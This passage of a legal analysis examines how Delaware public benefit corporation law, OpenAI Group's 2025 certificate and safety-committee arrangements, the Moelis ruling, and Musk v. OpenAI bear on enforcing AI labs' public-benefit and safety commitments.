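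A plaintiff might try to avoid section 365(c) by relying on section 102(b)(7), which denies exculpation for a "knowing violation of law" as well as for acts not in good faith. Section 365(c) mentions good faith and loyalty but not knowing violations. The plaintiff would argue that section 365(a) is a law, and that directors who deliberately refuse to do the balancing it requires have knowingly violated it. The text allows this reading, but a court would probably reject it. A careless failure to balance was never bad faith, so section 365(c) would protect almost nothing if it did not protect deliberate failures.

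Conflicts of interest are a more promising basis for a challenge, since section 365(c) does not protect directors who have one. Under the same section, however, owning the company's stock is not a conflict by itself unless it would be one in an ordinary corporation. This rule makes sense in an ordinary corporation, because a director who owns shares wants what the other stockholders want. In a PBC, the stockholders' interests may compete with the public's, yet the statute treats a director with a billion dollars in shares as disinterested, even though that director has a large personal reason to favor the stockholders.

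A director with a large stake in the lab's main chip supplier could well have a conflict if the release would sharply increase chip sales. Cook noted that section 365(c) does not make clear whether the conflict must affect the directors who made the decision or could affect any board member. Cook seemed inclined to think that the MPower directors would have been protected either way, but they had not relied on the section, so the opinion left the question open. If only the deciding directors' conflicts count, a lab could leave the director with the chip investment off the committee that votes on releases.

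### What opting in would change

A certificate of incorporation could provide that a failure to balance counts as bad faith. Directors could then owe damages for it, and the company might be unable to cover their costs. But the directors would still have the safe harbor in section 365(b), and the public would still have no right to sue.

In the earlier hypothetical, a lab's fully briefed directors release a model despite a failed safety test. The table shows how the result would vary with what the board did if the lab were a PBC with an exculpation clause and none of the directors had a conflict.

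| What the board did | Certificate is silent | Certificate opts in |
|---|---|---|
| Weighed all three interests and released the model | No breach | No breach |
| Was grossly negligent and never learned of the failed test | Breach of care, but no damages | Damages possible if the clause covers careless failures |
| Knew of the failed test and refused to consider the public | Probably no damages | Damages possible |

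The hypothetical board would probably fall in the first row. Its directors knew the test results and spent an afternoon considering them. A few lines in the minutes about the risk to the public would make their position very strong. Opting in would not change this, because the clause penalizes directors for failing to balance the interests, and these directors did balance them, even if badly.

The case is harder if the minutes record only a discussion of revenue. Section 365(b) requires directors to be informed and disinterested and to avoid an irrational decision, but it does not expressly require balancing. Read literally, it would protect directors who understood the danger but did not consider it when deciding. The MPower plaintiffs argued that the safe harbor should not apply without evidence of balancing, but Cook dismissed their version of the argument because they had alleged no supporting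 facts.

The literal reading is hard to accept because section 365(a) would then require almost nothing of a well-briefed board. Cook also remarked that a plaintiff could conceivably show bad faith by alleging that directors had "utterly failed to attempt to" balance the interests, although section 365(c) would then be an obstacle to damages. If a court agreed that the safe harbor requires some attempt at balancing, the board that considered only revenue would have breached its duty. The directors would still owe no damages if the certificate were silent, but they might if it contained an opt-in clause.

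Even then, damages would depend on a loss to the company, and the release might be profitable. Opting in would probably have more effect before the vote, because directors who knew they might have to pay personally would insist on a proper discussion of the danger, and some might change their minds.

The same clause could be used against a cautious board. Directors must balance three things, one of which is the stockholders' financial interests, so a board that held back a profitable model without considering the cost to investors would also have failed to balance them. That lawsuit is more likely than one against an incautious board, because only stockholders can sue and holding back the model costs them money. A lab that opts in for the sake of safety should limit the clause to deliberate failures to consider the public benefit or the people at risk. If the clause also covered honest mistakes,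 directors might be personally liable for them, and good candidates might refuse to serve.

The wording of section 365(c) seems to allow a limited clause of this kind, although Cook had no reason to consider one. Gibson Dunn advises PBCs to check whether their certificates have changed the default.

### Who can sue over the balance

Under Section 367, only stockholders who own, alone or together, at least 2 percent of the company's outstanding shares can sue to enforce the balancing requirement. For a company listed on a national stock exchange, the threshold is the lower of 2 percent or shares worth $2 million on the day the suit begins. Two percent of a $100 million company is $2 million, so the dollar threshold applies to any listed company worth more than $100 million.

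This matters a great deal for a company as large as Anthropic. A private funding round valued it at $965 billion in May 2026, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range* (2026). Two percent of that is $19.3 billion. In November the company offered its shares to the public at $83 each, which valued it at about $1.5 trillion, as Oreskovic (2026) reported in *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*. At that price, a $2 million stake is 24,097 shares.

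| | Private company valued at $965 billion | Listed company at $83 a share |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 2 percent of the shares | $2 million of stock |
| Stake needed | $19.3 billion | About 24,100 shares |

The stake needed in the private company is 9,650 times as large. Very few investors could have put $19.3 billion into a single company, and those who could had much to gain from fast releases. A $2 million holding is small for a pension fund. Stockholders can also combine their shares, so 241 people with 100 shares each could meet the threshold at the offering price. If the price doubled, about half as many would be enough.

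Going public therefore helps enforcement far more than any of the 2020 amendments did. But it doesn't make a claim easier to win, because the safe harbor is the same for listed and private companies. The MPower plaintiffs owned about 30 percent of the shares, well above the 2 percent they needed to sue, and still lost at the first stage.

Section 367 also leaves the ordinary conditions for a derivative suit in place. Under section 327 of the General Corporation Law, for instance, a stockholder suing on the company's behalf must generally have owned shares when the conduct occurred. Someone who bought $2 million of stock to challenge a release from the month before would not meet this condition.

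The ownership threshold covers "any other type of action" to enforce the balancing requirement, with no exception for public officials, who would have to sue under some other law. It does not apply to claims based on other duties, so a stockholder with a single share could still allege that directors had knowingly broken a safety statute or had made no attempt to monitor safety. The company would probably reply that the monitoring claim was really a complaint about balancing. The better answer is that directors of every Delaware corporation have a duty of oversight, and becoming a public benefit corporation should not free a lab's directors from it.

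### Dropping the status

A company stops being a PBC when it amends its certificate to remove the public benefit, or when it merges into a company that is not a PBC. Until 2020, either step required approval from two-thirds of the outstanding voting stock. Amendments to the statute that year removed this requirement. Unless the certificate requires more, the board now needs approval from only a majority of the outstanding voting stock, as it would for most other certificate amendments.

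Potter Anderson presents the change as a way to encourage companies to adopt the form, and it does make converting easier. In 2013 an existing corporation needed the approval of 90 percent of every class of stock to become a PBC. Investors may also be more willing to back a PBC if they know they can end that status. But a company's public benefit is a weaker promise if the people who would profit from breaking it can repeal it by a simple majority.

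Directors who propose dropping the status presumably must still balance the three interests, and the safe harbor would protect an informed decision. Stockholders have no such duty and can vote to remove the public benefit because they expect the company to make more money without it.

xAI shows how quietly this can happen. Elon Musk founded the company in 2023 as a benefit corporation in Nevada, that state's version of a PBC. It had given up the status by May 2024, while Musk was suing OpenAI for allegedly abandoning its own public mission. The change attracted little attention until August 2025, when CNBC reported on the company's Nevada filings.

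Chapter 78B of the Nevada Revised Statutes is stricter than Delaware's statute in requiring a two-thirds vote to end benefit status and an annual report that measures the company against a third party's standard. But a two-thirds vote is not much of an obstacle for a private company whose founder and a few allies hold most of the votes. Nevada is more lenient on director liability. Its general corporate statute protects directors from damages unless they committed intentional misconduct, fraud or a knowing violation of law, even if the company has no exculpation clause.

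A Delaware lab can make its public benefit status harder to lose by requiring, in its certificate of incorporation, a supermajority vote or the consent of a particular stockholder with no financial interest in the change. The clause should cover mergers as well as amendments. Otherwise a majority of stockholders could end that status by approving a merger into an ordinary corporation, without amending the benefit provisions.

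## OpenAI Group's 2025 certificate and its safety-and-security clause

On October 28, 2025, Delaware approved a certificate of incorporation for OpenAI Group PBC, according to Donovan's *OpenAI Officially Forms Delaware Public Benefit Corporation*. The certificate makes an exception to the balancing requirement that applies to every public benefit corporation (PBC). On safety and security issues, directors may consider only OpenAI's mission. OpenAI accepted this safety-and-security clause in a deal with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who could have sued to stop its restructuring.

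### The restructuring agreements

The California Attorney General's memorandum of understanding (2025) is a signed agreement of 28 numbered paragraphs, dated October 27. Delaware's attorney general, Kathleen Jennings, issued a Statement of No Objection the next day, subject to conditions summarized in the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). The two states' conditions are nearly the same. In its *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), Not For Private Gain counts 20 concessions in them.

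California's memorandum is between the attorney general and the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation. OpenAI Group is not a party, although many of the promises concern what it will do. Renny Hwang, who signed for the nonprofit, was deputy general counsel of OpenAI OpCo, LLC, one of the companies the nonprofit is supposed to supervise. If OpenAI Group failed to act as promised, the attorney general would most naturally pursue the Foundation for failing to make its subsidiary comply.

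Paragraph 24 of the memorandum sends disputes to the Superior Court in San Francisco. Under paragraph 27, the memorandum has no expiry date and ends only if both sides agree in writing. It sets no penalties and does not mention enforcement by anyone else, so a user or a former employee would have trouble suing on it. California's attorney general is elected, and a future one could agree to end the memorandum or never enforce it.

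### Class N shares

The Foundation controls OpenAI Group through Class N common stock, which no one else holds. These shares let it appoint every director and remove any of them at any time. Its control therefore doesn't depend on its ordinary stake, which was 26 percent when the restructuring closed.

Other stockholders can remove directors too. Not For Private Gain cites a provision in Article V of the certificate that lets stockholders remove directors by a two-thirds vote, but no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. According to OpenAI, Microsoft held about 27 percent at closing, and employees and other investors held 47 percent. If every share carried one vote, removing a director over the Foundation's objection would have required Microsoft's support and, counting Microsoft's shares, about 90 percent of the stock that the Foundation didn't own.

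That makes cautious directors unlikely to be removed for now, and the Foundation would choose their replacements anyway. But removal gets easier as the Foundation's stake shrinks. Not For Private Gain (2026) estimated that a March 2026 funding round might have cut the stake to 22.3 percent, and the Foundation may also sell shares to pay for its grants.

Paragraph 7 of the memorandum lists actions for which OpenAI Group needs the Foundation's prior written approval, and quotes the certificate for most of them. OpenAI Group needs approval to

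- amend its corporate governance guidelines;
- "amend any provision of Article III (Public Benefit)," which states the mission;
- sell material assets or agree to a "Deemed Liquidation Event," a term that usually covers a merger or sale of the whole company;
- issue more Class N stock;
- create or issue other stock that can vote in elections of directors, with an exception for some Class B shares; or
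- change the certificate or bylaws in a way that disproportionately harms the holder of Class N stock.

These approval rights last only as long as the Foundation holds Class N stock. Under paragraph 2, the Foundation's board decides whether to give up that stock.

### What the clause covers

Under the safety-and-security clause, described in paragraph 8, OpenAI Group's directors may consider only the mission, not stockholders' financial interests, on safety and security issues anywhere in OpenAI's business. The same rule applies to members of the Safety and Security Committee (SSC), a committee of the Foundation's board, when they act in that role.

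The safety-and-security clause is stricter than OpenAI's earlier LLC agreement, which put the mission ahead of profit but let managers consider both. If two release dates served the mission equally well, the LLC's managers could have picked the more profitable one, but OpenAI Group's directors may not choose on that basis if the date is a safety issue.

However, the clause covers much less than the LLC agreement did. Not For Private Gain regretted in 2025 that it did not expressly extend to other decisions in which profit and the mission might conflict, such as lobbying. It is also unclear what the clause does cover. In September 2026 the group reported that OpenAI had not publicly explained how it interprets "safety and security." Releasing a model that has failed a test for dangerous capabilities is plainly a safety issue, and the budget of the team that runs the tests probably is too.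 Selling a chatbot to schools is a business decision that also raises safety issues. If the directors treated it as a business matter, they would apply the ordinary balancing requirement, and people outside the boardroom would not know.

As the memorandum describes it, the clause binds the board and the SSC but not the employees who decide each day how to test a model or how closely to monitor it. The board could order officers to follow the same rule, but the memorandum doesn't require it to.

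The clause still allows directors to consider money. A company that runs out of cash cannot do much for its mission, so a director may properly argue that a delay would lose revenue needed for safety research. But the clause forbids directors from treating investors' gains as a reason in themselves. Directors can respect that distinction in good faith, though a judge may struggle to tell from the minutes whether they did.

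### Sections 141(a) and 365(a)

According to the memorandum, the clause is "consistent with Section 141(a)" of Delaware's General Corporation Law. Under that section, the board manages the corporation unless the statute or the certificate provides otherwise. But section 365(a) requires a PBC's board to balance three interests in managing the company, including the stockholders' financial interest. Directors barred from considering that interest can hardly balance it, so the clause may go beyond what the law allows in a certificate.

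OpenAI could defend the clause by citing the second sentence of section 141(a). If a certificate alters the board's role, the board's statutory powers and duties are exercised or performed "to such extent and by such person or persons" as the certificate provides. The duty to balance is in the same chapter, so on this reading a certificate can limit that duty. OpenAI could add that section 365(a) concerns how directors manage the company as a whole and does not require every interest to count in every decision. Investors' interests still count in pricing, hiring and acquisitions. Giving the mission full weight on safety would then be one way to strike the balance, and investors could read the clause in a public document before they bought shares.

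A stockholder challenging the clause would compare section 365(a) with section 365(c), which governs when a failure to balance counts as bad faith. Section 365(c) lets the certificate change its rule, but section 365(a) has no such wording, which suggests that the General Assembly meant balancing to be mandatory. Section 361 also applies the ordinary corporate rules to a PBC "except to the extent this subchapter imposes additional or different requirements," so the specific duty in section 365(a) would override the general permission in section 141(a). And if a certificate could exclude investors' interests from safety decisions, another company's could exclude the public benefit from every decision about revenue, and that company would be a PBC in name only.

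OpenAI seems to have the better argument, though not by much. The clause favors the public benefit that the PBC form exists to promote, and most of the company's decisions remain subject to balancing. By contrast, a certificate that ignored the public benefit in every decision about revenue would leave almost nothing to balance. But OpenAI's argument weakens as the meaning of "safety and security" broadens. If nearly everything an AI company does counted as a safety issue, the clause would nearly abolish the balancing requirement, and a court would have more reason to strike it down.

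No court appears to have ruled on the question as of early December 2026. Critics of the restructuring assumed such a clause was possible. Not For Private Gain wrote in its May 2025 letter that PBC directors would owe no primary duty to the mission unless the certificate modified their default obligations. Both attorneys general evidently agreed that a certificate could modify those obligations, but their view would not bind a judge.

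Striking down the clause would help a reckless board more than it would hurt a cautious one. Cautious directors could still weigh all three interests and decide to hold a model back, and the statute's safe harbor would protect that decision if it was informed. But reckless directors would gain a new defense, because they could then lawfully consider investors' profits.

The uncertainty also makes it hard for directors to decide what to write in the minutes. Since the MPower ruling in July 2026, lawyers have advised PBC boards to record that they considered each of the three interests. On a safety issue, that record would be evidence that OpenAI Group's directors had broken the clause. Following the clause is safer for them. If a court later struck it down, the directors would have failed to balance the three interests, but section 365(c) should protect them from damages as long as OpenAI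 Group's certificate exculpates its directors and keeps the default rule.

If the clause is valid, it may expose directors to more liability than an ordinary PBC certificate would. Section 365(c) excuses only a failure to balance, and a director who knowingly considered investors' profits in a safety decision would have violated a separate requirement of the certificate. Under *Disney*, that looks like intentional disregard of a known duty, which is bad faith, and an exculpation clause would not bar damages.

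A stockholder might also avoid section 367, which limits suits over balancing to holders of at least 2 percent of a private company's shares. A summary of a November 2025 interview with the lawyer Tyler Whitmer, in 80,000 Hours' *OpenAI*, assumes that this threshold applies to suits over the safety clause. At the March 2026 valuation of $852 billion, a 2 percent stake would be worth about $17 billion. A smaller stockholder could argue that the suit is about enforcing the clause, not balancing. That argument works if section 141(a) lets the certificate set the balancing requirement aside, but not if the clause is valid only as a way of striking the balance, since a suit to enforce it would then be a suit about balancing.

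### The committee's contract

Until October 2025 the nonprofit managed the business, so its Safety and Security Committee could give the business orders. OpenAI Group now has its own board, and a resolution of the Foundation's board does not bind another corporation. Paragraph 9 of the memorandum therefore requires a contract between the Foundation and OpenAI Group that gives the committee "an effective approval right" over OpenAI Group's actions relating to safety and security, "consistent with current practice prior to the Recapitalization."

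Under paragraph 11, the SSC can also require measures to reduce risk, up to halting a release, even when the release would be allowed under OpenAI's own risk thresholds. Paragraph 10 requires the chair to be a Foundation director with no seat on OpenAI Group's board. The chair may attend all of that board's meetings and receives whatever safety information its directors receive. The first chair under the agreement was Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University.

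These powers are broad, but the documents that define them are private. The memorandum refers to a written consent that the nonprofit's board adopted on September 15, 2024. In September 2026, Not For Private Gain was still asking OpenAI to publish that consent, and OpenAI had not disclosed the terms of the contract either.

It is therefore unclear what happens when the committee does nothing. If the SSC has a right of approval, a release must wait until the committee agrees. If it has only a power to halt, a release can go ahead unless the committee objects. "Effective approval right" could describe either arrangement. The difference matters for a committee of part-time directors because, if they run short of time, releases would be delayed under a right of approval but would go ahead under a power to halt.

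### *Moelis* and section 122(18)

As recently as 2024, it was doubtful whether a Delaware corporation could give a stockholder this kind of veto by contract, because of a case involving the investment bank Moelis & Company. Moelis later advised Delaware's attorney general on the finances of OpenAI's restructuring.

The bank Moelis & Co went public in 2014. Its founder, Ken Moelis, kept control through an agreement that required the company to get his approval for most important decisions. A pension fund for firefighters in West Palm Beach, Florida, sued in 2023. In February 2024 the Court of Chancery held that the agreement violated section 141(a), as Richards, Layton & Finger's *West Palm Beach Firefighters’ Pension Fund v. Moelis & Co* describes. That section allows only the statute or the certificate to take power away from the board, and the agreement was a private contract. The same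 vetoes could have been lawful if the company had put them in its certificate.

Such agreements were common, so the ruling alarmed many companies and their investors. The court had written that businesses must conform to the law, "not the other way around," but also that the General Assembly could decide what stockholder agreements may do, and the General Assembly did so within months. Saul Ewing's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Key Corporate Governance Ruling* explains that Senate Bill 313 added section 122(18) to the General Corporation Law, confirming that a board can grant stockholders such rights by contract.

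The amendment took effect on August 1, 2024, and did not apply to the pending appeal, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Moelis* (2026). The amendment lets the board decide what the corporation must receive in return for its promise, even if that is only the stockholder's agreement to act or refrain from acting. The certificate still overrides such a contract, and terms that would be illegal in a certificate do not bind the corporation.

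The Delaware Supreme Court reversed the Chancery ruling on January 20, 2026, but only because the pension fund had sued too late. Because a certificate could lawfully have contained the same terms, the agreement was at most voidable, so it stood unless someone challenged it in time. Governance Intelligence reports that the claim arose in 2014, when the company signed and disclosed the agreement, and that the court applied a three-year time limit by analogy. Debevoise's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Court of Chancery’s Ruling in Moelis* (2026) notes that the justices did not decide whether the vetoes were valid.

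The SSC's contract is in a much stronger legal position than Ken Moelis's agreement was. Section 122(18), which allows such contracts with stockholders, had been in effect for more than a year when the October 2025 memorandum called for the contract, and the Foundation is a stockholder. The committee should be able to stop a release even if a court struck down the safety-and-security clause because directors must balance competing interests. Section 141(a) would let a certificate give a stockholder a veto over model releases, so a contract may do the same.

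If a stockholder found another flaw in the contract, it is hard to say how long they would have to sue. In *Moelis*, the time limit ran from a public disclosure of the agreement, but OpenAI has disclosed only that the SSC should have a contract, not its terms.

A greater weakness is that the parties can rewrite the contract. Unlike a certificate amendment, this needs no public filing, so OpenAI Group and the Foundation could narrow the meaning of "safety and security" without telling the public. They would have to send California's attorney general any material amendment "promptly," and paragraph 11 requires advance notice of material changes to the SSC's authority. If OpenAI Group ignored the contract, the Foundation would be the party entitled to sue for breach.

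### Who must agree to a change

The memorandum protects some parts of this structure better than others. The table covers changes that could weaken safety oversight.

| Change | Foundation's consent | Notice to California's attorney general |
|---|---|---|
| The mission | Required | 21 days |
| The safety-and-security clause | Required | Not specifically listed |
| A change of control, or a material cut in Class N rights | Required | 21 days |
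| The SSC's authority | The Foundation's board decides | In advance, with no set period |
| The SSC's contract | Required, as a party | Promptly, if the amendment is material |
| OpenAI Group's governance guidelines | Required | None listed |
| OpenAI's published safety policy | None listed, though the SSC may have a say | None listed |

Under paragraph 19, the 21-day notice period runs before the Foundation consents. The attorney general cannot veto the change but has time to investigate and go to court. Under paragraph 20, a notice that omits material facts does not count as filed, and the Foundation must pay the reasonable cost of any experts the attorney general's office hires to review the change.

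The safety-and-security clause is in Article III of the certificate, so OpenAI Group cannot amend it without the Foundation's approval. The notice requirement gives the clause less protection because it covers changes to the company's mission, and an amendment could delete the clause without changing the sentence that states the mission.

The attorney general would argue that deleting the clause breaks paragraph 8. OpenAI might reply that paragraph 8 only describes what the certificate "contains," whereas paragraph 11 promises that the SSC "has and will continue to have" its authority. The attorney general should win that argument, because the words "It is therefore agreed" introduce the whole list of promises, including paragraph 8, and the clause would have been worth little if OpenAI could delete it a day later. But the office might not learn of the amendment until OpenAI Group had filed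 it.

Mergers may be another gap. The certificate's protection for Class N rights, as quoted in the memorandum, expressly covers changes made by merger, but the quoted wording on Article III does not. A merger into a company without the clause might therefore not count as "amending" Article III. In practice, the Foundation could block most such mergers through its right to approve a sale of the company, and other wording in the certificate may cover the rest.

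The Foundation could also give up its Class N stock, which would end its approval rights under paragraph 7. That would probably count as a change of control and require 21 days' notice, but the memorandum does not define the term.

OpenAI is considering a stock market listing in 2027, which may test these protections because companies often adopt a new certificate when they go public. The Foundation would have to approve any change to Article III, and any material cut in its Class N rights would require notice to the attorney general. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm that the Class N powers and the SSC's contractual rights will survive the listing.

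### Nine directors with two jobs

The approvals are a weaker safeguard if the same people request and grant them. When the restructuring closed, every Foundation director except Kolter also sat on OpenAI Group's board. In July 2026, both boards added David Vélez of Nubank and Robin Vince of BNY (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*). Vélez and Vince both run companies that are OpenAI customers.

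Paragraph 14 required the Foundation to have, within a year, a second director who served only on its own board. The Foundation met the deadline in September 2026 by appointing Paul Christiano, who led OpenAI's alignment work from 2017 to 2021. Christiano also joined the SSC and attends OpenAI Group's board meetings as a non-voting observer, according to the OpenAI Foundation. After his appointment, nine of the Foundation's eleven directors sat on both boards, according to *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review from October 2026.

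If OpenAI Group's board proposed to weaken the safety clause, nine of the eleven people deciding whether the Foundation should agree would also sit on the board that proposed it, and six votes make a majority. When those directors vote on the Foundation's behalf, they owe their duties to the Foundation, its mission and the public. Paragraph 21 requires annual training to remind them of this, which OpenAI Group's chief compliance officer helps to provide.

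OpenAI defends the overlap as a way "to avoid fragmented governance." This argument has some merit, because a Foundation director who also sits on OpenAI Group's board knows what the company is planning, while outside supervisors often learn too late. But that director is also supervising plans he or she helped to make. Not For Private Gain argued in 2025 that if most of the Foundation's directors were loyal mainly to the company, the Class N shares would serve chiefly to protect those directors from large stockholders such as Microsoft.

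The SSC is somewhat more independent. In November 2025 its other members were Adam D'Angelo, Paul Nakasone and Nicole Seligman, all of whom sat on both boards. If nobody has left since Christiano joined, two of its five members have no seat at OpenAI Group. The safety-and-security clause bars the other three from considering investors' interests when they act for the committee, so they would not have to weigh duties to the stockholders against the mission.

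### The release vote at OpenAI Group

In the earlier hypothetical, fully briefed directors release a model despite a failed safety test because a competitor is about to launch. The law would probably protect them at an ordinary PBC, but at OpenAI Group the result would depend on why they wanted to beat the competitor.

If the minutes show that the directors worried about lost subscriptions and the price of the coming share offering, the directors have broken the clause. Having also considered the mission would not excuse them, because the clause bars them from considering investors' interests at all. A stockholder would have a plausible claim of bad faith and, by suing before the release, could seek an injunction. Damages would still require a loss to the company.

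The directors might instead argue, as they could have under the old LLC agreement, that humanity is safer if OpenAI stays ahead of less careful companies. That argument would probably satisfy the clause, which limits the reasons directors may act on but doesn't require them to respect a failed test.

The SSC is the stronger check because it can stop the release whatever the directors' reasons for it. OpenAI Group's directors would struggle to keep this decision from the committee, since its chair receives the same safety information they do. The committee is more likely to miss a problem that staff settle themselves and never take to the board.

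If the committee refused and OpenAI Group released the model anyway, the Foundation could sue to enforce the contract and could replace OpenAI Group's directors. Nine of the eleven people deciding whether to take either step would have taken part in the release vote. If they did nothing, California's attorney general could sue the Foundation under the memorandum, and either attorney general could argue that the Foundation's directors had failed in their duty to the mission.

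A board that held the model back would be in a strong legal position. The certificate forbids directors to consider investors' losses in a safety decision, even if those losses ran to billions of dollars. If a court struck down the clause, the directors would probably still have the safe harbor.

A release would be hardest for an outsider to challenge if the committee had approved it. The contract would not prevent the release, and a court would give the Foundation's directors much the same deference it gives the directors of a business. An attorney general would need evidence that the committee's members had approved the release for commercial reasons and used the mission as a pretext. In 2025, Not For Private Gain urged both attorney general offices to require the committee to document important decisions as it makes them, with evidence that it considered only the mission.

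## Musk v. OpenAI and who may enforce a public-benefit promise

Elon Musk helped found OpenAI in 2015, gave it about $38 million and left its board in 2018. When he sued in 2024 over its shift toward a for-profit structure, he was not a director, an investor or a public official, so he had to show that his donations gave him a right to enforce OpenAI's mission. In May 2026 a jury found that he had sued too late. The judge dismissed his claims without deciding whether OpenAI had made him an enforceable promise or broken one.

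### From a "Founding Agreement" to a charitable trust

Musk first sued OpenAI in a California state court in February 2024, mainly for breach of contract, although he and OpenAI had never signed a contract. His complaint described a "Founding Agreement" that he had pieced together from OpenAI's certificate of incorporation and the founders' emails. In June 2015, for example, Altman had proposed that a foundation own the lab's technology and use it "for the good of the world," and Musk had answered, "Agree on all." OpenAI denied that any such agreement existed. Musk withdrew the suit in June 2024 and filed a new one, *Musk v. Altman*, in federal court that August.

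In January 2026, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers sent four of the new suit's claims against OpenAI, Altman and Brockman to trial, according to MLex's *OpenAI, Microsoft fail to scuttle Musk's US claims over for-profit conversion* (2026). Musk alleged

- breach of charitable trust, meaning that OpenAI had used his gifts for something other than the charitable purpose he gave them for;
- fraud, meaning that the founders had made promises they did not intend to keep;
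- constructive fraud, which covers misleading someone to whom one owes a duty of trust, even without intending to deceive; and
- unjust enrichment, meaning that the defendants had unfairly kept a benefit.

The jury decided only the first and last of these. Musk had also accused Microsoft of interfering with a contract between him and OpenAI, according to the January order on FindLaw. But the jury's only question about Microsoft was whether it had aided a breach of trust.

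A charitable trust arises when someone hands over property intending the recipient to hold it for a charitable purpose. The giver needs no special words or signed document, but must have meant to impose a duty, not just to express a hope. Musk said he gave on the conditions that OpenAI stay a nonprofit and be open source. He had to prove that those conditions existed and that OpenAI had broken them.

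OpenAI's lawyer Sarah Eddy told the jury that Musk gave the money without conditions, so he had no charitable trust to enforce (Michigan Public, 2026). California courts treat everything a charitable corporation owns as held in trust for the purposes in its founding documents, so OpenAI would have had to spend even an unconditional gift on those purposes. But if Musk attached no conditions, he would have had no more right to enforce those purposes than any other member of the public.

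In March 2025 the judge refused to block OpenAI's restructuring while the case went on, because whether a trust existed was "a toss-up," according to Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*. She also noted evidence that Musk had considered turning OpenAI into a for-profit company himself. But she thought the public interest justified an early trial, and Fortune (2025) reported that she would be inclined to stop the conversion if Musk proved a trust. In January 2026 she still considered the evidence unclear, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk*, and left the question to a jury.

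### A verdict about dates

OpenAI had two defenses that would work even if it had broken a promise. One was "unclean hands," the rule that a court may refuse to help a plaintiff who has behaved badly in the same matter. OpenAI accused Musk of trying to hire away its employees to build a rival. The other defense was that Musk had sued after the legal time limit.

A plaintiff has three years to sue for breach of a charitable trust. Musk filed on August 5, 2024, so his claim was late if he knew, or should have known, of the breach before August 5, 2021. OpenAI pointed out that his direct donations stopped in 2017 and that it set up its for-profit arm in 2019. Musk replied that the breach was incomplete, or at least unknown to him, until Microsoft invested $10 billion in 2023. According to Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission*, the judge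 had twice declined to decide whether the claim was late herself because it was a dispute of fact.

On May 18, 2026, after three weeks of testimony, the nine jurors deliberated for less than two hours and unanimously agreed with OpenAI that Musk's claims were filed too late. Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* reports that they therefore never reached the claim against Microsoft or the unclean-hands argument. The verdict was only advisory, but Judge Gonzalez Rogers adopted it the same day and dismissed both claims as untimely, according to Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026).

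Both sides claimed more than the jury decided. OpenAI's lead lawyer, William Savitt, said the finding confirmed that the suit was a "hypocritical attempt to sabotage a competitor." Musk wrote that Altman and Brockman had plainly enriched themselves by "stealing a charity" and that the only question was when. The verdict form shows answers only to questions about the time limit, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a calendar technicality* (2026).

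Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. In late May, his lawyers were preparing for the appeal and for a possible second phase on his antitrust claims (Swift, 2026, *Following OpenAI win over Musk, doubts remain about antitrust claims*). No appellate ruling appears to have followed by early December. Appeals courts rarely disturb findings of fact, and the judge said there was so much evidence for this one that she had been "prepared to dismiss on the spot," according to the Miami Herald.

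The time limit for suing is a particular problem for anyone trying to enforce a mission, because a lab can move away from its mission in small steps. OpenAI added a for-profit arm, took money from Microsoft, later took much more, and then restructured. A donor who sues at the first step may be told that no breach has occurred yet, but waiting until the last step risks a ruling that the time limit has expired. A signed agreement could reduce this problem by specifying which event counts as a breach.

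The verdict does not bind the attorneys general, who were not parties. California gives its attorney general ten years to sue over a charitable trust, so a claim based on the events of 2019 could be timely until 2029. But both attorneys general accepted OpenAI's restructuring in 2025 on negotiated terms, and it would be awkward for them to challenge it now.

### Who may sue for a charity

If a trustee steals from a trust for two children, the children can sue. A charity's beneficiaries are the public, or a large and changing part of it. If every one of them could sue, a charity might spend its donations fighting lawsuits from people who disagree with its choices, and winning one case would not prevent another. States therefore give the job of enforcement to the attorney general, who acts for everyone. This arrangement is weak when the attorney general is short of staff, reluctant to fight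 a large local employer, or satisfied with terms that others consider too weak.

Other people can sue if they have a special connection to the charity. For nonprofits formed in California, section 5142 of the state's Corporations Code allows suits by the charity itself, its officers and directors, people with a contractual or property interest in the assets, and anyone the attorney general authorizes. OpenAI's nonprofit is a Delaware corporation, so section 5142 may not govern it, but similar rules are common.

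Directors can sue because they are responsible for the charity and there are few of them. In *Holt v. College of Osteopathic Physicians and Surgeons* (1964), the California Supreme Court let a minority of a medical college's trustees challenge the majority's plan to stop teaching osteopathy. An OpenAI director who thought the rest of the board was abandoning the mission might have done the same, but Musk had left the board six years before he sued. If the directors who left after firing Altman in 2023 had sued before leaving, and California's rule applied, they could have continued the case. The state's Supreme Court had held in *Turner v. Victoria* in August 2023 that a director who loses a seat during a lawsuit keeps the right to pursue it.

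Donors find it harder to sue, and whether they can depends largely on the written terms of the gift. The Carl J. Herzog Foundation gave the University of Bridgeport money for scholarships, which went to nursing students until the university closed its nursing school. Connecticut's Supreme Court ruled in 1997 that the foundation could not sue because it had not reserved a right to control the gift. In 2005 a California appeals court let another donor sue over a $1 million professorship at the University of California, Los Angeles, because the gift came with written conditions.

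Musk's case fell between these two. He had no gift agreement like the one in the California case, but he claimed to have set conditions in conversations and emails. *A different take on the Musk v OpenAI preliminary injunction* quotes a commentary saying that the judge regarded his standing as uncertain in March 2025. In January 2026 the judge rejected OpenAI's argument that he had lost standing by sending money through an intermediary. The ruling was generous to donors but did not settle whether he had set the conditions.

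Musk asked the court to make OpenAI and Microsoft pay up to $150 billion to OpenAI's nonprofit, to remove Altman and Brockman, and to undo the for-profit structure. Winning would not have directly enriched him, because a person who enforces a charitable trust normally recovers money for the charity. A donor therefore needs a strong motive to pay for such a case. Musk's ownership of a competing AI company gave him one, but OpenAI could use it against him.

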